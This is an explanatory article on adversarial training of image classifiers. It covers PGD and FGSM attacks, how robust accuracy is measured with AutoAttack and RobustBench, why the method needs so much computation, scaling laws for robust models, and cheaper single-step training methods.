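# Why adversarial training is expensive and poorly understood

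## What is adversarial training, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network more resistant to inputs altered to cause errors. An attack algorithm searches for a slight change to each training input that raises the network's error, and the network is trained on the altered inputs. This takes several times more computation than ordinary training on unaltered data, and researchers do not agree on why it works or why it sometimes fails. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of that from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as deer and trucks.

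Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that they could change an image classifier's answer almost at will by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. As a remedy, the group added adversarial examples to the training data of a small classifier of handwritten digits, generating them separately for each layer and constantly refreshing the pool. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits rose above 98.8%, against 98.4% for a comparable network trained without them. But each example required a slow numerical optimisation, so the method was impractical until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found an attack that needs only one gradient.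 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to a stronger attack that takes several steps, and most later work either builds on their version of adversarial training or competes with it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model errs. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually every perturbation up to a size ε, the perturbation budget, in some norm. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may independently rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, so it permits a larger change to a few pixels.

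The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then identify it. Robustness also depends on the threat model. A network that resists ℓ∞ perturbations may be much less resistant to perturbations allowed under another norm.

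### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x with labels y. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss the attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the perturbation and 𝒟 is the data distribution. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, which finds the perturbation that most increases the loss with the weights fixed. The minimum outside is the outer problem, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but in practice an attack only approximates it.

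The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function discards how steep the slope is, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point:

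$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set after each step. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. The attack starts from a random point in the allowed set. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The number of steps often appears in the attack's name, so PGD-20 uses twenty steps.

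One round of PGD adversarial training runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random starting point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the PGD steps on the whole batch.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, on the attacked batch, with the original labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

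The attack steps in the middle of the training loop account for most of the extra computation. Later methods often keep this loop but change the loss. TRADES (2019), for instance, penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

The weight update treats the attacked images as ordinary training data, although the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights change. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, since common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. However, they observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

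### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved by hand. If the weights are (2, −1, 1), the input is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and the label is +1, the score is the weighted sum, 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The score is positive, so the prediction is correct. With ε = 0.25, the attacker lowers the score most by moving each input value 0.25 against the sign of its weight, so the worst perturbation is (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25). This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The score is now −0.1, so the prediction flips, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for this label, rises from 0.34 to 0.74.

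Of the eight ways to move all three values by 0.25, only this one flips the prediction. For the same reason, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in both training and testing. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, it classified 13.8% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 82.1% for the same kind of network adversarially trained on FGSM examples.

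If a linear model has n weights of average size m, the worst perturbation shifts its score by εmn, so with enough inputs the shift can be large even when ε is small on each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 98.4% accuracy. Under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, its accuracy fell to 1%. Because FGSM finds the worst allowed perturbation for a linear model, 1% is the model's true worst-case accuracy at that ε.

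Adversarial training of a linear model does not require a search for the worst perturbation. It is enough to subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score in favour of the correct label, then train as usual. This does not work for a deep network, because its gradient changes within the allowed set. The direction that increases the loss fastest at the original image may be the wrong one a little further out, and the loss can have many separate peaks. Training therefore relies on an approximate attack.

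To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at distinct peaks in the loss, all of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks trained with their method, but badly for many others.

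### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Evaluations normally report both clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy, which is measured on test inputs altered by a named attack. On CIFAR-10, the larger network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The same adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

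The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard for the usual norm limits, even for a single-layer network, so no known method scales to large models. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that input, but an attack can also miss examples that exist. Attacks therefore give a figure at or above the true share, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

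Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the classifier's answer on a given input. This bound is often far too low to be informative, but it sometimes nearly meets the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, mention a digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. At the time, certified defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget.

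If an attack is weak because it takes too few steps, adding more fixes it. Gradient masking is a worse problem because more steps may not help. It makes the model's gradients useless to the attack, so the model looks robust when it isn't. In the linear example, multiplying all three weights by 1,000 is enough to cause this. The score becomes 900, every prediction stays the same, and the perturbation (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25) still flips the answer. But the gradient of the logistic loss now contains the factor 1/(1 + e^900), which a computer rounds to zero. FGSM therefore leaves the input unchanged, PGD stays at its starting point, and the input will usually pass as robust.

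Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67%. Their full set of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, was enough to make plain PGD far more effective. (The model's own authors had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better test.)

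Masking was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Some defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the researchers ran the step normally when computing the model's output but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. PGD adversarial training, also among the nine, withstood their evaluation. They found no sign of masking, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%.

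Athalye and colleagues also list as symptoms of masking that a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, that an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Two other symptoms are that a much larger ε does not make the attack more successful and that an unlimited ε does not make it succeed every time. Other researchers began to use the list as a sufficient test, though Athalye and colleagues had not claimed it was one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses some cases, so a model without the symptoms may still have masked gradients.

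### AutoAttack and RobustBench

As long as each group chose its own PGD settings, robust accuracies from different papers were hard to compare, and most were too high. Croce and Hein traced the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and added that most papers tried no other kind of attack. Their replacement, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

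- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

The second attack's new loss addresses the scaling problem. In its basic form, it divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 therefore leaves the loss unchanged. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so a model that prevents one attack from working must still resist the others.

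Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models that had no random component. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the full set of attacks, which is a strong argument against relying on a single attack. The figure for the model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack replaced PGD as the common test because of these results and because it has no settings to get wrong.

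AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, which suggested that AutoAttack's estimate was too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning when that margin exceeds 0.2 points. The model should then be tested with an adaptive attack, which a person designs for that specific defence.

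RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and also records a lower accuracy if another attack finds one. It excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an internal optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable for them. These rules exclude some defences that may be sound, which Croce and colleagues accept in order to keep the results comparable. AutoAttack remains the leaderboard's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

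*Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255, and their robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. Even the best model misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under attack. The leaderboard also lists clean accuracy, but *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that it has no ordinarily trained models for comparison. *VanillaBench* supplies these models and finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary clean accuracy than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

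## Why does adversarial training need so much computation?

Adversarial training needs so much computation partly because the attack must run before every weight update, which multiplies the computation for each image. Robust models also need more training images and more parameters than ordinary ones. An ordinary training run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images processes 10 million images. The model at the top of RobustBench in April 2026 processed 500 million during training, each with a ten-step attack.

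### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the network's prediction and the loss, and a backward pass computes gradients from the loss. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes for each weight update. An attack with K steps adds K pairs, so training with PGD-10, a ten-step attack, needs eleven pairs per update.

The true ratio is lower than eleven, because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. At each layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass computes a second product of about the same size to carry the gradient to the layer below, and a third to find the gradient for the layer's own weights. An attack step changes only the image, so it can skip the third product. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, an attack step takes about 2 and a weight update about 3. By this estimate, PGD-10 training takes 10 × 2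 + 3 = 23 units per image, about 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. The ratio is still eleven if the code computes the unneeded weight gradients anyway.

| Training method | Estimated units per image | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM (one step) | 5 | 1.7 |
| PGD-7 | 17 | 5.7 |
| PGD-10 | 23 | 7.7 |
| TRADES with ten steps | 27 | 9 |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give the figure for TRADES in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and they checked it with a software counter of arithmetic operations. The ten attack steps take 20 units, and the attack needs 1 more for the prediction on the clean image. The loss then takes 2 units for forward passes on the clean and attacked images, and 4 for the backward pass through both. Reusing the clean prediction would save 1 unit.

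*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2026) estimates that PGD-10 training takes around ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which lies between the two estimates above. Robustness tests need a lot of computation for the same reason. According to the paper, a PGD attack of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as a single prediction, which is again 2 units per step.

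### Measured times

The gap in running time tends to be smaller. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or 100 times through the training images. PGD adversarial training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996, a ratio of 3.5. Pan and Yao do not state how many steps the PGD attack took. The pass count predicts a ratio of 23/5 = 4.6 for ten steps and 17/5 = 3.4 for seven, the number used in the original method of Mądry and colleagues.

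They did not time ordinary training either, but we can estimate the time from their two figures. If the PGD attack took seven steps, its six extra steps account for the 4,958-second difference, or 826 seconds each. Subtracting one step from the FGSM time leaves 1,170 seconds for ordinary training, so PGD training took about 5.9 times as long. This is close to the 5.7 in the table.

The attack more likely took seven steps than ten. With ten steps, the same calculation gives 1,445 seconds for ordinary training and a ratio of 4.8, well below the predicted 7.7. About ten minutes of fixed overhead, such as loading images and testing checkpoints, would explain the difference, but it should matter less in longer runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of larger images, both runs took about four times as long. With a ten-minute overhead, the ratio would have risen above 4, but it stayed at 3.5. Overhead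 could still explain the difference if it grew with the dataset.

The hardware also affects the ratio. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Underutilized GPU* (2025) points out that adversarial training can leave part of a GPU idle, and how much depends on the GPU and the size of the model. Its method, AttackRider, uses this idle capacity to call the attack less often without making each call slower. An extra operation may add little time when a GPU has idle capacity, so a slowdown measured on one machine may not hold on another.

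### Why the steps cannot run in parallel

A GPU can attack every image in a batch at once, and several GPUs can share a large batch, but the steps on any one image must run in order. Each step needs the gradient at the image the previous step produced, and in a deep network that gradient changes from point to point. The order would not matter for a linear classifier, because its gradient with respect to the input points the same way everywhere.

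PGD-10 runs ten forward and backward passes in sequence before each weight update, and the attack on the next batch cannot start until that update is finished. Perturbations from one epoch also cannot be reused unchanged in the next, because they were the worst ones only for the old weights.

Running the steps in sequence saves memory, since each step can overwrite the previous step's intermediate results. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 1.30 GB for PGD adversarial training and 1.39 GB for FGSM training. There is also some room for attacks that use less computation, because the steps repeat much of the same work. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues found that the values inside the network became highly similar from one step to the next after a few steps, especially if the network was adversarially trained.

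### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple kind of data that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is an unknown vector of d numbers with length √d, z is random Gaussian noise and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. With noise at that level, any learning method that is to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε needs a number of examples of order at least

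$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

For example, suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. The learner multiplies its one example by the label and uses the result, θ + 6z, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but over 10,000 inputs the noise largely cancels. On a new example, the score in favour of the correct label averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time.

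An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up instead of cancelling. As in any linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 48,500 here, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 12,100, and accuracy falls below a third. Averaging nine examples shrinks the noise in each weight from 6 to 2, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 4,500, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

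The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with binary inputs, in which linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each input to the nearest permitted value removes the perturbation and needs no extra data. No such simple step removes perturbations of the usual size from photographs.

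Experiments with synthetic images show a large benefit from more data on CIFAR-10. The images come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only real images, it reached 56.9% robust accuracy under PGD-40. When 90% of the images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, it reached 73.8%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%, so not all of the benefit was specific to robustness. The network was a vision transformer, a design that usually needs a lot of data even in ordinary training.

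### Why robustness may need larger models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason for using very large models. Their law concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input that caused it. A model with a small L is smooth, so a slight perturbation cannot change its output much. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of dimension d, the law states that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

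$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are generally enough to memorise n labels, but the law then implies that L is at least √d. A smooth fit needs about nd parameters, d times as many.

The law assumes that the labels contain some random noise and that the model fits them more closely than it could without partly memorising them. The model's output must also vary in a controlled way with its parameters, which excludes some artificial constructions. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and some other distributions have this property.

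The proof uses the fact that a smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. As a result, the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n noisy labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of matching the labels. Rearranging this inequality gives the law.

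For the CIFAR-10 training set, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A ResNet-18 has only about 11 million parameters, while the largest robust models have several hundred million. This comparison is rough, because the law leaves out constants and real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. It also breaks down for models trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. In that case nd exceeds a trillion, but the model trains on most images only once or twice and has little chance to memorise them. The law explains why smooth memorisation takes a large model, but it is much less helpful in explaining why the best robust models have to be so large.

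A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it mathematically. If a model with squared loss has Lipschitz constant L and clean training loss R, its robust training loss under perturbations of length up to ρ is at most (√R + Lρ)². But its robust test loss cannot fall below the variance of the label noise, because nothing in the input predicts that noise.

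Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1. Then the robust training loss is at most 0.04 and the robust test loss is at least 0.25. The model is smooth and looks robust on its training data, but it does much worse on new data because it has memorised noise.

More and colleagues then asked whether attacks change how smooth a model can be. Earlier work had extended the law to any bounded data distribution, but with a weaker lower bound on L of order n^(1/d). Attacks did not change this order when they considered all functions with a given L. When they considered only functions with small loss, which training aims to find, the bound also depended on ρ. For images, a bound of this order hardly restricts the model unless the constants are very large, because n^(1/d) is only about 1.004 when n = 50,000 and d = 3072.

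### How robustness grows with computation

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly. They trained eight WideResNets, convolutional networks common in this field, with between 6 and 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic images at seven levels of quality. Every run used TRADES with ten attack steps and, with minor exceptions, used each image only once. The study took more than 230 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

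They then fitted formulas that predict the test loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of the images. For a fixed quality, the main formula is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

In this formula, L is the loss, a mixture of clean and adversarial loss. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinitely many images. B and E also depend on image quality, which the group measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), or how far a set of generated images departs from real ones. They fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on the best images and the quality terms to three other datasets. The formula accurately predicted the results on two datasets left out of the fit.

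A training run took about 7,822 × N × D operations. Dividing 7,822 by the 27 units of a TRADES update gives about 290 operations per parameter for a single forward pass. This figure is so large because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

With good synthetic images, the formula implies that N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. If the available computation grows tenfold, the best model has about 3.0 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many images. With the poorest images, a simpler fit implies that much more of the computation should go toward a larger model, since additional images of that quality help little.

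By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give the network's depth and width), was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on many more images, and reached 71.59%. Each prediction by the smaller model takes less than a third of the computation. They needed 20% fewer training operations to match the old record. They also estimate that halving the model from the best size for a given amount of training computation requires only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for anyone who intends to use the model heavily.

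Their largest model, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training it took over 10²¹ operations on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images and some real ones.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

Further scaling improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available. At the same rate, their best model's 10²¹ operations would take one GPU about 27 days.

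The prediction extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. As another check on the plateau, three of the researchers and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated the team's best model. If people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

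The group judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class. The usual budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes too large to preserve the correct label, at least when the attack targets a highly robust model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Three participants from one research team are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the model's measured error comes from invalid test images.

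Scale without adversarial training seems to help less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. The attacks included geometric masks and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change, so these figures are not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

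### The current record and its cost

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same trained network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack designed to get around the added operation, and the leaderboard ranks it by the lower figure.

Wu and colleagues report a higher result of their own, 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, from a large vision transformer. They trained it for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, or 500 million images in total. At 3.18 updates per second, with 1,024 images per update, this took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of 128 of Google's AI chips. By the ninefold estimate for TRADES, ordinary training on the same images would have taken less than five hours. After 2,000 epochs, the same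 network reached only 72.17% under AutoAttack.

All these records depend on synthetic images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic images very similar to the test images may inflate the scores. Pan and Yao argue that with hundreds of millions of generated images, the boundary between training and test data blurs. RobustBench does not count the synthetic images as extra data.

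A good generator will produce some images close to the test images even if it has never seen them, because both resemble the training set. A very large collection of new photographs would do the same, so similarity alone does not make a score false. But it makes methods hard to compare when only some of them use synthetic data. Pan and Yao therefore exclude such data from their benchmark, where PGD adversarial training with weight averaging reaches 50.49% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. The leaderboard's best score is 23 points higher, a gap that reflects differences in data, model size and loss function together. A more direct way to check whether similarity inflates a score is to remove the synthetic images closest to the test set and train again, but for a model as large as the current leader, each run would take about another 10²¹ operations.

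## How far can a cheaper attack cut the cost?

For small image classifiers, an attack that needs less computation can cut the time for PGD adversarial training by 60% to 67% with almost no loss of robustness. The methods that achieve this use single-step training, in which the attack takes only one gradient step. Other methods keep several steps but avoid repeating work. Somewhat faster methods produce less robust models.

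### Using one gradient twice

The backward pass of a weight update already carries the gradient down to the first layer. Continuing it to the image takes little extra work and gives the gradient an attack needs. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use this one backward pass for both purposes. It provides only one attack step, so their method, Free, trains on the same batch m times in a row:

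1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the images.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move each pixel value by ε along the sign of its gradient, and clip the total perturbation to the budget.
4. After m rounds, go on to the next batch, with the last perturbation as the starting point.

Free divides the number of epochs by m, so the number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training. Each update needs one forward and one backward pass, compared with eight of each for PGD-7 training. But the attack gradient is always slightly out of date, because it was computed with the weights from before the update. With m = 8, training also returns to each image only an eighth as often.

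Free adversarial training starts the attack on one batch with a perturbation made for different images. *SORA* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, relates this starting point to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images.

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network with Free (m = 8) in 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. Free reached 46.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 45.8% for the PGD-7 model, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. With m = 2, Free's robust accuracy was only 33.9%, so its robustness does depend on the repeated steps. On CIFAR-100, Free with m = 8 had higher clean and robust accuracy than the PGD-7 model.

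Free also made adversarial training possible on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, in about two days on four GPUs. At ε = 4/255, a model trained with two PGD steps was more accurate under PGD-50 (36.4%, compared with 31.9% for Free), but it took 3.5 times as long to train.

### Skipping work inside the network

A perturbation can affect the network only through its first layer. Zhang and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *You Only Propagate Once*, or YOPO. One full pair of passes gives p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. YOPO then holds p fixed and takes n attack steps that involve only the first layer, f₀:

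$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \; p^{\top} f_0(x+\delta)\right)\right)$$

Another full pair of passes then recomputes p. If the attack computes p m times and takes n steps each time, it needs only m full pairs of passes for m × n steps. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes fifteen steps with five pairs, whereas PGD training with fifteen steps needs sixteen pairs.

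Holding p fixed treats the layers above the first as linear, which is reasonable only while the perturbation changes little. If the first layer is also linear, the gradient stays the same until p is next refreshed, so three small steps amount to one step three times as long. Shafahi and colleagues compared Free with YOPO's published result on the same kind of network. Free reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20 and YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98%, so the extra steps gave YOPO no advantage.

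Hou and colleagues' attack saves computation by skipping layers whose input has barely changed since the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold ρ, the attack reuses the layer's old output. That output does not depend on the new input, which would normally stop the gradient from reaching the image, so the attack passes the gradient back through the layer's weights as if it had recomputed the output. For the same amount of computation, this attack fooled image classifiers more often than PGD with fewer steps did, and its advantage was largest when little computation was available.

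Hou and colleagues lowered ρ from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs of training, so the attack was rough at first and exact at the end. Robust accuracy fell sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered as ρ declined. At the best setting, the method used less than 30% of the computation of PGD training and nearly matched its clean and robust accuracy.

That percentage counts operations in the layers, not seconds, and the time saved may be smaller. The attack still multiplies by a layer's weights on the backward pass, even when it reuses that layer's output. In the estimate of 23 units for PGD-10 training, the attack's backward passes take 10 units and the weight update takes 3. A method that saves only the attack's forward passes cannot bring the total below 13 units, or 57% of the original.

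### One step from a random start

Early attempts to train on FGSM examples produced models that failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why Free succeeded when it also takes full-sized FGSM steps. They suspected that the difference was the starting point, since Free starts from a leftover perturbation and plain FGSM from the unaltered image. Their method, FGSM-RS, starts from random noise:

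$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\left(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size α is 1.25ε, and each weight update needs two pairs of passes.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a model trained with plain FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten random restarts. Adding a random start and using a step of ε raised this to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 1.25ε raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 2ε, accuracy fell back to 0.00% because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks.

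Weak attacks had misled researchers before, so Wong and colleagues also checked small digit classifiers with an exact verification method. At ε = 0.1, this method proved 96.8% of predictions robust after FGSM-RS training and 96.7% after PGD training, so the robustness was real, at least for networks small enough to verify.

"Fast Is Better Than Free" reports training in 6 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 80 hours for the original PGD method. Most of that difference comes from changes other than the attack, namely a different network, lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The table gives the paper's times for reaching 45% robust accuracy with these changes.

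| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, so the other changes made PGD training about 284 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step made training another 2.8 times faster. The times per epoch for Free, FGSM-RS and PGD-7 are in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 8.0, which nearly matches the one, two and eight pairs of forward and backward passes they use. Free still took as long as PGD in total because it needed many more epochs.

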